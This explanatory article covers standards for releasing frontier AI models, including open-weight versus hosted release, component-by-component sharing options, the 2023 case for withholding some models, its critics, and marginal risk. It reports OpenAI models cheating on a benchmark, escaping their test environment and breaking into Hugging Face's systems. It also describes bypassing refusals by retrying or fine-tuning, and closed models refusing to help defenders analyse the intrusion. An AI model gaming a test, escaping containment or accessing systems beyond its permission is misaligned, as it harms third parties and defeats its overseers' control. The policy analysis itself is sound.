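# Standards for Sharing Frontier AI Models: Release Conditions, Withholding Thresholds and Enforcement

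## What it means to share a model, and who could set rules for it

Standards for sharing frontier AI models are agreed rules about when, and in what form, a developer may give other people access to its most capable models. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose abilities match or approach those of the best models of the day. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their strongest models on computers they control and sell access over the internet. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, also sells access to its best model, but publishes the model itself for anyone to download. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued that standard-setting bodies should help decide whether developers are free to choose between these approaches. Most of what follows starts from that proposal.

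### Weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

A model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, a program adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model does its task well. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights and uses about 104 billion of them in any one computation, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Someone who has the weights and a description of the network's structure needs only a little code to run the model. Seger and colleagues point out that a programmer can write that code or have a chatbot write it.

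Holding the weights also makes it possible to fine-tune a model, which means training it further, usually on a far smaller set of examples, to change how it behaves or what it can do. A hospital might fine-tune a model to read its own style of notes, while someone else might fine-tune the same model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Seger and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning takes roughly the knowledge taught in a graduate machine learning course, though teaching a model a new dangerous skill is harder than removing a filter because it requires suitable data and computing power.

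A safeguard is anything that keeps a model from causing harm, and whether it still works after someone downloads the model depends on where it is located. A company that hosts its own model can monitor what users ask for, run classifiers (smaller programs that flag dangerous requests or answers), ban accounts, and fix a weakness soon after someone finds it. These safeguards are part of the hosting service, so they are absent when someone runs the weights on a private machine.

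Other safeguards are in the weights themselves. The usual one is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests. This training is often easy to reverse, and sometimes users can get around it without reversing it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that testers met little resistance from the open models they examined. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro declined a few hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by retrying a small number of times.

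A developer can also keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that removing a model's safeguards exposes less. Stability AI's image generator Stable Diffusion shipped with a content filter in the accompanying code, which a user could remove by deleting one line. For later versions, the company removed inappropriate images from the training data instead. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot similarly cut hacking data before it released the model's weights. The effect is hard to judge without an uncut version for comparison, and K3.1 Pro was still good at hacking when AISI tested it.

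### Why nobody can recall a release

On 23 October 2026, Moonshot put K3.1 Pro on its own paid service and promised to release the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). For twelve days, the company could have restricted, altered or switched off the model. It lost those options when it posted the weights on Hugging Face, the main public site for such files.

Weights are files that anyone who has them can copy. At one byte per number, K3.1 Pro would take up about 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive, although running it takes many expensive chips. Once copies are on private machines, the developer cannot find, delete or fix them. Seger and colleagues observe that a developer may publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and that a person who exploits a flaw has every reason to keep the flawed version. Developers can lose control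 of the weights even after a restricted release. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers case by case, and within about a week somebody had leaked them to the public internet.

Users like open-weight models partly because of this permanence. Unlike with a hosted model, the provider cannot change or retire the model, and an organisation can run it privately without sending data to anyone. AISI counts both among the benefits of open-weight models.

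A safety authority can order a carmaker to recall a faulty car, but a developer can't recall model weights that others have downloaded. Rules about open-weight release therefore have to apply mainly before the upload, using the evidence available by then.

### "Open-weight" and "open source"

Software developers defined "open source" in 1998 to mean that anyone may view, use, change and pass on the source code, under a licence that meets ten criteria, including no discrimination against any group or field of use. Many people use the term more loosely, for any downloadable model. Meta described Llama 2, released in 2023, as open source, but its licence barred commercial use by companies with more than 700 million monthly users and forbade anyone to train other language models on its outputs. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition, called Meta's description misleading.

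Models raise a further difficulty, because it is not obvious what their "source" is. The weights are the product of training, so rebuilding a model or finding out what went into it also requires the training code and data. An open-weight release may include these, but nearly all leave something out. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative asks for. Some releases are complete, such as that of a Swiss public consortium, which published the weights, data and training code of its national model.

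Seger and colleagues deliberately use "open-source" in the looser sense, to mean that at least a model's architecture (the design of the network) and trained weights are public. They leave licences out of the definition because someone intent on serious harm would not be deterred by having to breach one. Their advice about open-sourcing is therefore about open-weight release.

### Norms, standards and laws

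Rules about sharing models can be norms, technical standards or laws, which differ greatly in force. A norm is a shared expectation, and people who defy it risk little beyond their reputation. Programmers have long expected one another to publish code, and many AI researchers extended that expectation to models. A technical standard is a document that an organisation adopts by an agreed procedure, with requirements specific enough to check. Either the developer or an outsider may carry out this check, which is called conformity assessment. Following a standard is normally voluntary. A law binds everyone within its scope, and a court or regulator can punish those who break it.

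In practice these overlap. A law can refer to a standard for technical detail, and under European product law a company that meets certain official standards is presumed to meet the law's own requirements. Governments also issue non-binding guidance. In 2026 the White House set up a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed frontier models for cyber risk, which reportedly did not cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. On binding rules, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, wrote in September 2026 that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

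Several kinds of organisation could write a sharing standard. The most formal are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards bodies. Experts draft each standard in committee and the members vote on it. This gives many countries a say, but an ISO standard commonly takes about three years. The ISO and IEC joint committee on AI produced ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on how an organisation manages its AI work. CEN and CENELEC are the European equivalents, and the European Commission has asked them for standards to support the EU's AI Act.

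National bodies can move faster. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models. CAISI and its British counterpart jointly examined one of Moonshot's earlier models, and NIST published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, about a week before Moonshot was due to publish the model's weights. China's equivalent standards body is TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standardisation. Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models, so if TC260 ignored a sharing standard, it would miss the developers it is most important to reach.

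Two bodies outside government could also set standards, though neither can compel anyone to follow them. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. It has the technical knowledge, but Seger and colleagues noted that its members had generally not open-sourced their most advanced models, and separately warned that companies might use safety as an excuse to gain a competitive advantage. The Partnership on AI has a wider membership that includes charities and universities as well as companies, and it had already written guidelines on publishing AI research.

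### The five recommendations of 2023

Seger and colleagues ended their paper with five recommendations:

1. Developers and governments should accept that open-sourcing certain very capable models will be too dangerous, at least when those models are new.
2. Developers should decide on the basis of a rigorous risk assessment, which has to consider how others might strip the safeguards or fine-tune the model for misuse.
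3. Before open-sourcing, developers should ask what they hope to gain by it and whether some other route, such as a staged release or special access for researchers and auditors, would get them there with less risk.
4. Standard-setting bodies, developers and open-source communities should together define fine-grained standards for when to release each component of a model.
5. Governments should oversee open-source models and enforce safety measures where the stakes are high enough, because developers may not adopt any of this voluntarily.

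The fourth calls for a "fine-grained" standard. The detail matters because a developer can publish or withhold the weights, training code, data and documentation separately, and each combination lets outsiders do different things. Training code without weights is most useful to those who can pay for a training run, and Seger and colleagues estimated in 2023 that the computing for a frontier model would cost $10–100 million. Weights and architecture together give outsiders a working model. A standard that distinguished only "open" from "closed" would either allow dangerous combinations or forbid harmless ones. The paper argues that the standard should stop dangerous capabilities from spreading and protect open-source practice where it is safe.

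The first step is therefore to research how far each combination of components allows people to use, reproduce and modify the model without restriction. The paper begins this work in an appendix and says that open-source communities should be central to the rest. It also reports that NIST and ISO/IEC had both published AI standards but did not seem to have addressed open release specifically. Once the research was done, a standards committee would know what people could do with a given release, but it would still have to decide how dangerous a model must be before that matters.

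Much of the paper's argument depends on models that did not yet exist. Seger and colleagues thought that open-sourcing had so far done more good than harm. In a footnote, they said they were not claiming that existing models were already too risky, and they declined to predict how risky the next generation would be. Elsewhere they called it "prudent to assume" that the next generation could be capable enough for extreme harm. These passages are in slight tension, but they are compatible if the second is read as advice on preparation. The call to withhold models depended on the forecast, but the call for risk assessments and standards did not. Seger and colleagues also allowed that withholding might be temporary, since a model too dangerous to publish now may become safe once defences improve.

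They wrote "highly capable" where others write "frontier" because the frontier moves. A model that can help someone build a weapon can still do so after a better model overtakes it, but a rule that covered only frontier models would no longer apply to it.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Three years on, the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and a few months behind the closed leaders. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes each open model's score on an index of many tests and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337 points, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, released two days earlier and the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368.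 Part of the lag is time passed since release. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and the figure will keep rising until a better open model appears. Developers may also have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

Other general measures give similar results. The research group Epoch AI has its own index, and its *Open-weight models* lists an average gap of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. The later gap was 8 points, which Epoch AI likened to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

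Such figures may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests could overstate the gap, because testers may run open models through outside hosting companies whose versions perform worse. Results on practical work are consistent with the private tests. Shortly before K3.1 Pro's weights came out, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that when Epoch AI gave six models eleven tasks from its own office, the open-weight ones struggled even with well-defined jobs.

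AISI estimated in July 2026 that the gap in hacking ability was four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks that each tested a particular skill, such as reverse engineering, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. The main example was a 32-step intrusion into a corporate network of about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI gives the long attacks less weight because it has fewer of them, and its simulated networks had no active defenders. According to NIST, CAISI also rated GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in hacking, but similar to GPT-5.2,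 from December 2025, in overall ability.

AISI attached a caveat to the July figure because two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made unusually large advances in April, and nobody could tell whether open models would repeat them. By the end of the year, one open model had caught up with the closed frontier of June. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), dated 8 December, AISI found that K3.1 Pro performed about as well as that June model on three new simulated networks with stronger security, though neither completed the hardest network. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held. Epoch AI's October estimate of the gap was longer, at six to seven months, but it concerned an earlier open model, GLM-5.3, and Mantell and Stewart caution that some of the scores behind it come from only a few tests.

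AISI treats the gap as time to prepare, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. But if the gap stays near its present length, abilities that only closed models have when an ISO committee starts work on a standard will be in downloadable models well before the committee publishes it.

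## Which parts of a model are released, and to whom

The fine-grained standard that Seger and colleagues proposed would have to specify, for each release it allowed or forbade, which component the developer shares and through which channel people receive it. The same weights pose a much greater risk on a public download page than on a supervised research server. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) found that AI companies' safety policies recognised this, but that the companies made access decisions in an ad hoc and opaque way. They had no common rule, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) observed that one company could freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

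### What each component lets people do

An appendix to Seger and colleagues' paper lists the components of a model and what someone can do with each. The table below condenses the list to seven components and gives architecture its own row, although the appendix includes it under training code.

| Component | What people can do with it alone | What they can do with it in combination |
|---|---|---|
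| Trained weights | Nothing | With the architecture: run or fine-tune the model at very low computing cost |
| Architecture | Learn how to train similar models | With the weights: the same |
| Inference code, which runs the trained model | Learn how to run such a model efficiently, and how the developer tried to prevent misuse | With weights and architecture: use the model immediately |
| Training code | Rebuild the architecture and learn how the developer trained it | With the training data and enough chips: train the model from scratch |
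| Training data | Study what the model learned from | With architecture and training code: train the model |
| Evaluation data | See how the developer measured the model's abilities | With the weights: check the developer's scores |
| Documentation | Learn which techniques make training efficient | With code and data: reproduce the model with less trial and error |

The combination of weights and architecture matters most for misuse. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) reports that most open releases consisted of little else.

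Retraining a model from its code and data takes computing power and good hyperparameters, which are settings such as the number of layers in the network. Developers find good values through expensive trial runs, and anyone who gets those values can skip the search. Training also draws on know-how that isn't recorded in any file. Seger and colleagues list this "tacit knowledge" as often very helpful, and sometimes necessary, for training advanced models. A developer that published every file would still have an advantage over newcomers.

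Developers also save snapshots of the weights during training. The appendix notes that people can run or fine-tune these partly trained versions too. An early snapshot may predate the refusal training, in which case its users would not need to remove any refusals. A standard that regulated only the final weights would not cover these snapshots.

Developers need to decide separately which components to release and who receives them. For example, outsiders can check a developer's claims more easily if they have the questions used in its evaluations. But if those questions end up in the training data of later models, those models will score well without being more capable, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls data contamination. A developer can avoid this by giving the questions only to a few evaluators.

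Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorts components into three groups by their most obvious use: the model itself, material for analysing its risks, and material for replicating it. Training data belongs in both of the last two groups, but the sorting still suggests a useful rule for standards. Data documentation and test results mainly help people analyse risks, so a standard could require developers to publish them even when they must withhold the model's weights.

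### From internal use to open download

Solaiman studied generative AI systems announced between 2018 and 2022 and placed their release methods on a six-level gradient: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, available through an API, downloadable, and fully open. More open releases let outsiders audit and study a system more thoroughly but leave the developer less power to prevent harm.

Staged release does not fit well on this scale because it describes when a developer moves between levels, rather than what people can do at each level. Solaiman also treats gating, or choosing who gets access, as a separate decision that a developer can make for both hosted and downloadable systems. A standard would be clearer with two scales, one for how much access people get and one for who gets it.

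When a model is only used internally, outsiders have no access to it and may not know it exists. They depend on what the developer chooses to show, and Solaiman mentions developers whose published samples contained only animals or human silhouettes. A hosted interface, such as a chat website, lets people type requests and read the answers. A programming interface, or API, lets their software do the same. With either interface, the provider keeps the safeguards of its hosting service but may reveal more about the model than it intends. For example, the research group EleutherAI used test results from OpenAI's interface to work out the undisclosed sizes of GPT-3 models.

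Some providers also offer hosted fine-tuning. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains a private copy of the model on them. The provider then runs that copy for the customer, who never receives the weights.

Researchers often need more than an interface. Studying how a model works internally, for example, can require its weights, which approved people can examine on the developer's own machines if the developer allows it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out levels of access for outside testers, based on what companies had said publicly about their practice. It leaves open how risky a model must be before testers need deeper access, a question a sharing standard would have to settle. Somebody must also choose which researchers get access. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, warn that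 a developer who admits only experts in a few priority fields may miss contributions nobody foresaw.

With a gated download, applicants receive the model files after identifying themselves and accepting a licence. Solaiman calls this technically unreliable, because researchers share files within their circles and the developer cannot monitor this. The leak of Meta's first LLaMA model is an example. Solaiman still considers gating a barrier, since it makes copies harder to get. Its drawbacks are that identity checks raise privacy concerns and that rules excluding whole countries prevent people there from benefiting. A standard for dangerous models would have to assume that a gated download could become public at any time.

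The last step is an open download, but Solaiman and colleagues argue that few people may be able to use a model that anyone can download. They estimated in early 2025 that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $200,000, and that running DeepSeek v3 took $256,000 worth of the newer H200 chips. At the same price per H200, the 20 chips needed to hold the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in memory would cost about $640,000.

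These sums are a weaker barrier than they look, because people can rent chips by the hour or pay a hosting company that already runs the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), published jointly by the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, argues that the cost of running and fine-tuning the largest open models concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. But it also points out that one such actor can remove a model's safeguards and pass the altered copy to many others. Cost therefore limits who can alter a model much more than who can use the altered copy.

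### Two ways of grading openness

Two schemes already classify releases in detail. The Open Source Initiative approved version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. To qualify, a developer must grant the same freedoms as for open-source software. Because people can't modify a system properly without the material an engineer would work from, the developer must also supply three things:

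- the weights and other parameters;
- the complete code used to train and run the system;
- information about the training data that would allow a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

Under the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI, a developer may leave out data that it cannot lawfully share, such as patients' records, as long as it describes the data in detail. A developer that calls only its weights open source must still release the code and data information behind them. When volunteers tried out the definition, Google's T5 and the Allen Institute's OLMo passed, while Llama 2, Grok and Mixtral failed, according to the Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*.

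A system either meets the definition or does not, whereas White and colleagues' Model Openness Framework has three classes, which together cover 17 components. Class III, the lowest, requires the architecture, the final weights, a technical report, evaluation results and short descriptions of the model and its data. Class II adds the evaluation data and the code for training, running and testing the model. Class I also requires the training data, the code that prepared it, a research paper and snapshots from key stages of training. Nearly every component needs an open licence. Developers classify their own models, and anyone can dispute a label.

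The schemes differ from Solaiman's gradient in how they treat licences. Solaiman placed BLOOM, a language model built by more than 1,000 researchers, at the fully open end. White and colleagues do not count it as open at all, because its licence, of a type designed to promote responsible use, restricts what people may do with it. The Open Source Initiative's volunteers thought BLOOM would probably pass their test with different licence terms.

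Neither scheme measures safety or was meant to. The Open Source Initiative calls responsible development "a separate conversation", and White and colleagues put safety, security and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) outside their scope. A small, harmless model with full documentation can therefore reach Class I, while a frontier model that could do far more damage gets no class if its weights come with a restrictive licence.

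The classes also don't help with decisions about withholding, because even the lowest, Class III, requires a developer to publish the weights and architecture. Classes II and I mainly add the means to check and rebuild the model, which are useful for safety, as White and colleagues say, because outsiders can trace a bias or a flaw to its source. But Class I also requires the snapshots, possibly including some from before the safety training.

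The labels still matter to a sharing standard because lawmakers use them. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source AI from some duties, and the Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) describes how lawmakers struggled to define the term. If a law relaxes its rules for open models, a developer can avoid some of those rules by meeting a definition of "open" that has nothing to do with risk.

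### Pairing the model with the release

The Partnership on AI came closer to a sharing standard with its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, first published in 2023. A developer selects a type of model (specialised, general-purpose or frontier) and then a type of release (open access, restricted access through a hosted service, closed development or a research release). The general-purpose type also covers advanced models with a narrow purpose. The Partnership on AI gives separate advice for each pairing and encourages developers to repeat the process after a significant update.

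A developer that restricts access to a frontier model should publish its plans for testing and managing risk before research begins. Before deployment, it should give outside evaluators enough access, computing power and time to do their work. Once the model is deployed, it should verify users' identity or eligibility, filter content, limit the rate of requests, monitor use and report serious incidents. It should also have criteria for restricting, suspending or retiring the model. Most of the duties after deployment are possible only because the developer still controls the model.

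Once a general-purpose model is openly available, its developer can no longer control how people use it. The Partnership on AI therefore divides the work of preventing harm among developers, people who adapt models, hosting sites and makers of applications. The original developer should filter harmful material out of the training data, and its tests may include fine-tuning the model to behave as badly as possible. It can also attach a licence that forbids harmful uses, but the Partnership concedes that such a licence is hard to enforce, conflicts with open-source norms and may drive users to models with fewer safeguards. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models despite an explicit ban in the licence.

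There is no such checklist for frontier models released with open access. The Partnership on AI recommends that developers "initially err towards staged rollouts and restricted access", and says open access may become viable once they have demonstrated adequate safeguards.

Much therefore depends on what counts as frontier, which the guidance does not make clear. One criterion is that a model significantly advances on the state of the art. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which trails the best closed models by a few months, would not meet it and could fall under the more permissive advice for general-purpose models. Another criterion is that the released product can take actions in the real world, which would cover a large share of current models, including many weak ones. The guidance advises developers to choose the higher category when in doubt, but leaves that judgement to them. A standard would need a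 test that gives the same result for a given model regardless of who applies it.

### Three hard cases

Customers who can fine-tune a hosted model gain some of the power that comes with having the weights, even though nobody outside the provider receives them. Solaiman's gradient treats fine-tuning as an extra function of a programming interface, and the Partnership on AI's release types do not distinguish it from ordinary hosted use. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used a closed model's fine-tuning service to remove its protections. Solaiman and colleagues add that customers can weaken safeguards this way without meaning to. However, the provider keeps the altered copy, so it can screen the uploaded examples, test the result and shut it down. A standard should therefore list hosted fine-tuning as a separate channel, with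 tests of what customers can turn the model into, but should not treat it as irreversible.

Publishing weights without training code is the most common kind of open release, but sources classify it differently. It fails the Open Source AI Definition, though it can reach Class III of the Model Openness Framework with the right documents and licences. Solaiman calls it downloadable but not fully open, while Tse and colleagues consider weights alone enough for an "open release". A rule about misuse should use Tse and colleagues' definition. People can fine-tune the model with free public tools, so withholding the developer's training code barely hinders them. Developers who withhold the code should still get less credit for transparency, because outsiders can't reproduce the model and flaws are harder to trace.

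The third case is a small model trained on a larger model's outputs, a technique called distillation. DeepSeek distilled its own R1 reasoning model into much smaller ones, and Solaiman and colleagues note that a version with 8 billion parameters performed relatively well and could run on a personal computer. An outsider could also distil another developer's model by collecting its answers through a paid interface and training on them. A licence can forbid this, as Llama 2's did, but the ban is no easier to enforce than other licence terms.

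Seger and colleagues' list of components omits outputs, although every user of a hosted model receives them. A standard should include them, because training a smaller model on them (distillation) can transfer part of a withheld model's ability to a model that someone else then publishes. Testing the smaller model itself is safer than classifying it by the larger model's abilities or by its own size. Distillation often loses some ability, and small models are the easiest to run privately.

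### One model, eight ways to share it

Suppose a company has trained a frontier model with 400 billion weights, about the size of Llama 3.1 405B. The table shows what would change as the company gave outsiders more access. Only the last option would satisfy the Open Source AI Definition or earn a class in the Model Openness Framework, although outsiders can have their own copies of the weights from the gated download onwards. The gated download fits none of the Partnership on AI's release types well, because it gives people a copy of the model without making it public.

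| Option | What recipients get | What they can do | What the company can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing | Read what the company chooses to publish | Change, restrict or delete the model |
| Chat website | Outputs | Ask questions; save answers as training data | Filter, monitor, block users, withdraw the model |
| Programming interface | Outputs in bulk | Build products; collect training data much faster | The same, and limit the rate of requests |
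| Hosted fine-tuning | Use of an altered copy | Change the model's behaviour, including its refusals | Screen the examples, test the copy, delete it |
| Researcher access on the company's machines | Supervised use of the weights | Study the model's internals; test it without filters | Log the work, end access |
| Gated download | Weights, architecture and inference code, for approved applicants | Run, alter and copy the model in private | Refuse new applicants; sue those who break the licence |
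| Open weights with a restrictive licence and no training code | The same files, for anyone | The same, with no application | Publish a corrected version; sue those who break the licence |
| Everything under open licences | Also training code, data, snapshots and full documentation | Also trace flaws to their source and, with enough chips, retrain the model | Publish a corrected version |

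## The argument for withholding some models, and its critics

Seger and colleagues argued in 2023 that developers should keep the weights of some future models private. Their argument can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some highly capable models, existing or soon to exist, could enable extreme harm.
2. Publishing a model's weights lets people remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot undo the release.
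3. With such models, open release would help attackers more than defenders.
4. Other ways of sharing a model provide much of the benefit of openness at less risk.
5. Developers should therefore not publish the weights of some models, at least at first.

The conclusion covers only some models, so a person can accept it and still think developers were right to publish every open model so far.

### Whether a model could enable extreme harm

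Seger and colleagues used "extreme harm" to mean significant physical harm or disruption to key functions of society. They were thinking of models that help non-experts obtain biological weapons, or that make attackers far better at hacking critical infrastructure.

Critics reply that a model may contain dangerous information without making anyone better able to cause harm. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics is already on the internet. They cite two studies from 2024 in which language models gave people no significant advantage over internet access in finding the information needed for a biological attack. They add that information may not be the main obstacle to such an attack.

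Those studies used models that are now old, and newer tests cover practical know-how as well as facts. OpenAI ran one before it published its open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). On questions about tacit laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, the open model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. The top models, open and closed, came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, though making a weapon takes much more than answering questions well.

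The evidence on hacking is more direct. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models trying to cheat on a benchmark broke out of their test environment, exploited a previously unknown software flaw and got into Hugging Face's production systems. The models were closed and the harm was far from extreme, but nobody had asked them to break into a real company. The premise is easier to defend for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, although extreme harm remains a forecast in both cases.

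### Removable safeguards and irreversible release

Supporters of open models largely concede this premise. In July 2026, 25 companies and other organisations signed Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), accepting that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that developers cannot control the weights after release, and that altered versions are hard to trace.

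Critics object that closed models are not safe either. The letter points out that attackers can breach or misuse closed models, which can also fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. Kapoor and colleagues add that a hosting company may not recognise misuse. An attacker and a program's owner could both ask a model to find flaws in the program, and their requests would look the same.

A company that hosts its model can act when it discovers a failure, and can still publish the weights later if they turn out to be safe. Wrongly withholding a model deprives people of its benefits for as long as the delay lasts, while wrongly publishing it creates a danger that lasts as long as the model is useful to attackers. This difference favours waiting when better evidence is coming and the delay does little damage.

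### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Publishing the code of ordinary software has generally helped defenders, because many people can look for bugs and everyone can install a fix once somebody has written it. Seger and colleagues expected highly capable models to be different. Attackers could alter the model and also study its weights for weaknesses that would otherwise be hard to find. Defenders would need more time and money to research those weaknesses, and often there would be no simple fix.

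The Hugging Face break-in became the main counterexample. The company first tried to analyse the attack with closed commercial models, which refused because they could not tell its investigators from attackers. It then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines to examine more than 17,000 actions and contain the intrusion, according to Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*. Kapoor and colleagues give a more general reason to expect defenders to benefit: defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do and can scan them for flaws first.

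A provider could have solved Hugging Face's problem by relaxing the refusals for verified security teams, but this would help only teams the provider had already approved. Many defenders are small organisations or volunteers who maintain a single piece of software.

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) turns this concern into a mathematical model. Withholding an AI model delays only people who have no other way to get something similar. A state agency might steal the weights, distil the model or use a foreign one. A volunteer maintainer usually can't steal the weights or distil the model.

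Suppose a group finds an adequate substitute at a constant average rate of λ per year. The chance that it still has none after *t* years is

*e*<sup>−λ*t*</sup>

An immediate open release would raise a group's chance of having the capability at a given date by the chance that the group would otherwise still lack a substitute. Commey's baseline sets λ, the annual rate of obtaining a substitute, at 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, or average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. Without release, the attackers would have a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute after one year, and the defenders a 50% chance. Release would therefore improve the defenders' access more than the attackers'.

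The model also includes opportunistic attackers, who lack the means to find a substitute and would misuse an AI model only if it were easy to get. For them λ is close to zero, so release raises their chance of having the capability by almost 100 percentage points. Whether release does more good than harm depends on how many such attackers there are, how much damage they do and how much defenders prevent. Commey says that release is not justified merely because attackers find substitutes faster. The rates are assumptions, and in the simulations each of four policies, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted release, came out best for some set of values.

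Biology may favour attackers more than computing does. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in July 2026 that a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He gave the American COVID-19 vaccine programme as an example. A software company can send out a fix over the internet, but a vaccine has to be developed, manufactured and given to people one at a time. The premise is therefore more plausible for biological weapons than for hacking, while the opposite is true of the first premise, and a standard that treated every dangerous capability alike would not account for these differences.

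### Whether other channels can provide the benefits

Seger and colleagues identified three benefits of open release: outsiders can evaluate the model, progress is faster, and control over AI is spread more widely. They thought staged release, researcher access and wider participation in decisions about AI could provide some of the same benefits, though each has shortcomings.

Hosted models don't suit some kinds of research. Scientists who want to repeat an experiment need the same model to remain available, but companies regularly retire hosted models. Kapoor and colleagues also mention researchers who needed a model without safety filters to simulate human behaviour, including toxic speech. A special access programme could meet both needs, but only if the developer agreed. Most open releases don't support every kind of research either, because they leave out the training data.

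The concentration of power is harder to address. If the best models are available only from a few companies, those companies decide who may use them, at what price and for what purposes. Kapoor and colleagues object that this lets a developer alone define acceptable model behaviour, while people with the weights can make a different choice. The open letter adds that a few closed providers would become "single points of failure". Commey notes that hosting can expose users' requests to the provider. Researcher access and staged release do little to solve these problems while the provider remains in charge. Public participation could do more, but only if companies or governments gave up some of their control.

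Open weights are only a partial remedy for concentration in the AI industry. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that releasing them would reduce concentration among chip makers and cloud companies, whose products everyone needs to train and run large models. They also note that developers of open models usually get less user feedback, which makes it harder for them to keep up.

Withholding would also concentrate more power if it covered more models. As long as open models trail the best closed models by only a few months, people who dislike the leading companies have a good alternative. A standard that withheld every model above a fixed level of capability would eventually cover most useful models as the technology improved, and open models would fall further behind. Withholding a model "at least at first" therefore concentrates much less power than withholding it indefinitely, provided somebody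 reviews the decision.

### Restraint when others publish anyway

Even if all four premises are true, one developer's restraint may achieve little. If an American company withholds a model and a Chinese company publishes a similar one three months later, attackers get the capability anyway, and the American company loses users and influence. The open letter warns that premature restrictions could "drive innovation overseas".

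Three months may still be valuable if defenders use the time well, and AISI treats the gap as time to prepare. The objection is also weaker against a shared standard than against restraint by one company, because under a standard the rival would be expected to wait too. For that to work, the standard would have to include China. Amodei accepts that safety testing would need to be global to work, and thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because it is in China's interest. There is some precedent for Chinese restraint, since Z.ai let selected security partners examine GLM-5.3 before it published the weights.

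Another weakness of the objection is that every developer can use it. Each can point to the others' models and say that its own adds little risk, and each may be right while the total risk keeps rising. A standard needs a way to measure how much risk one release adds in order to assess such a claim.

### Marginal risk and how to assess it

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

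A model can therefore be dangerous but have a low marginal risk, if people could do the same harm without it. Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing marginal risk, to be applied to one kind of misuse at a time. They tried the steps on the automated search for software flaws and on fake sexual images of real people made without their consent.

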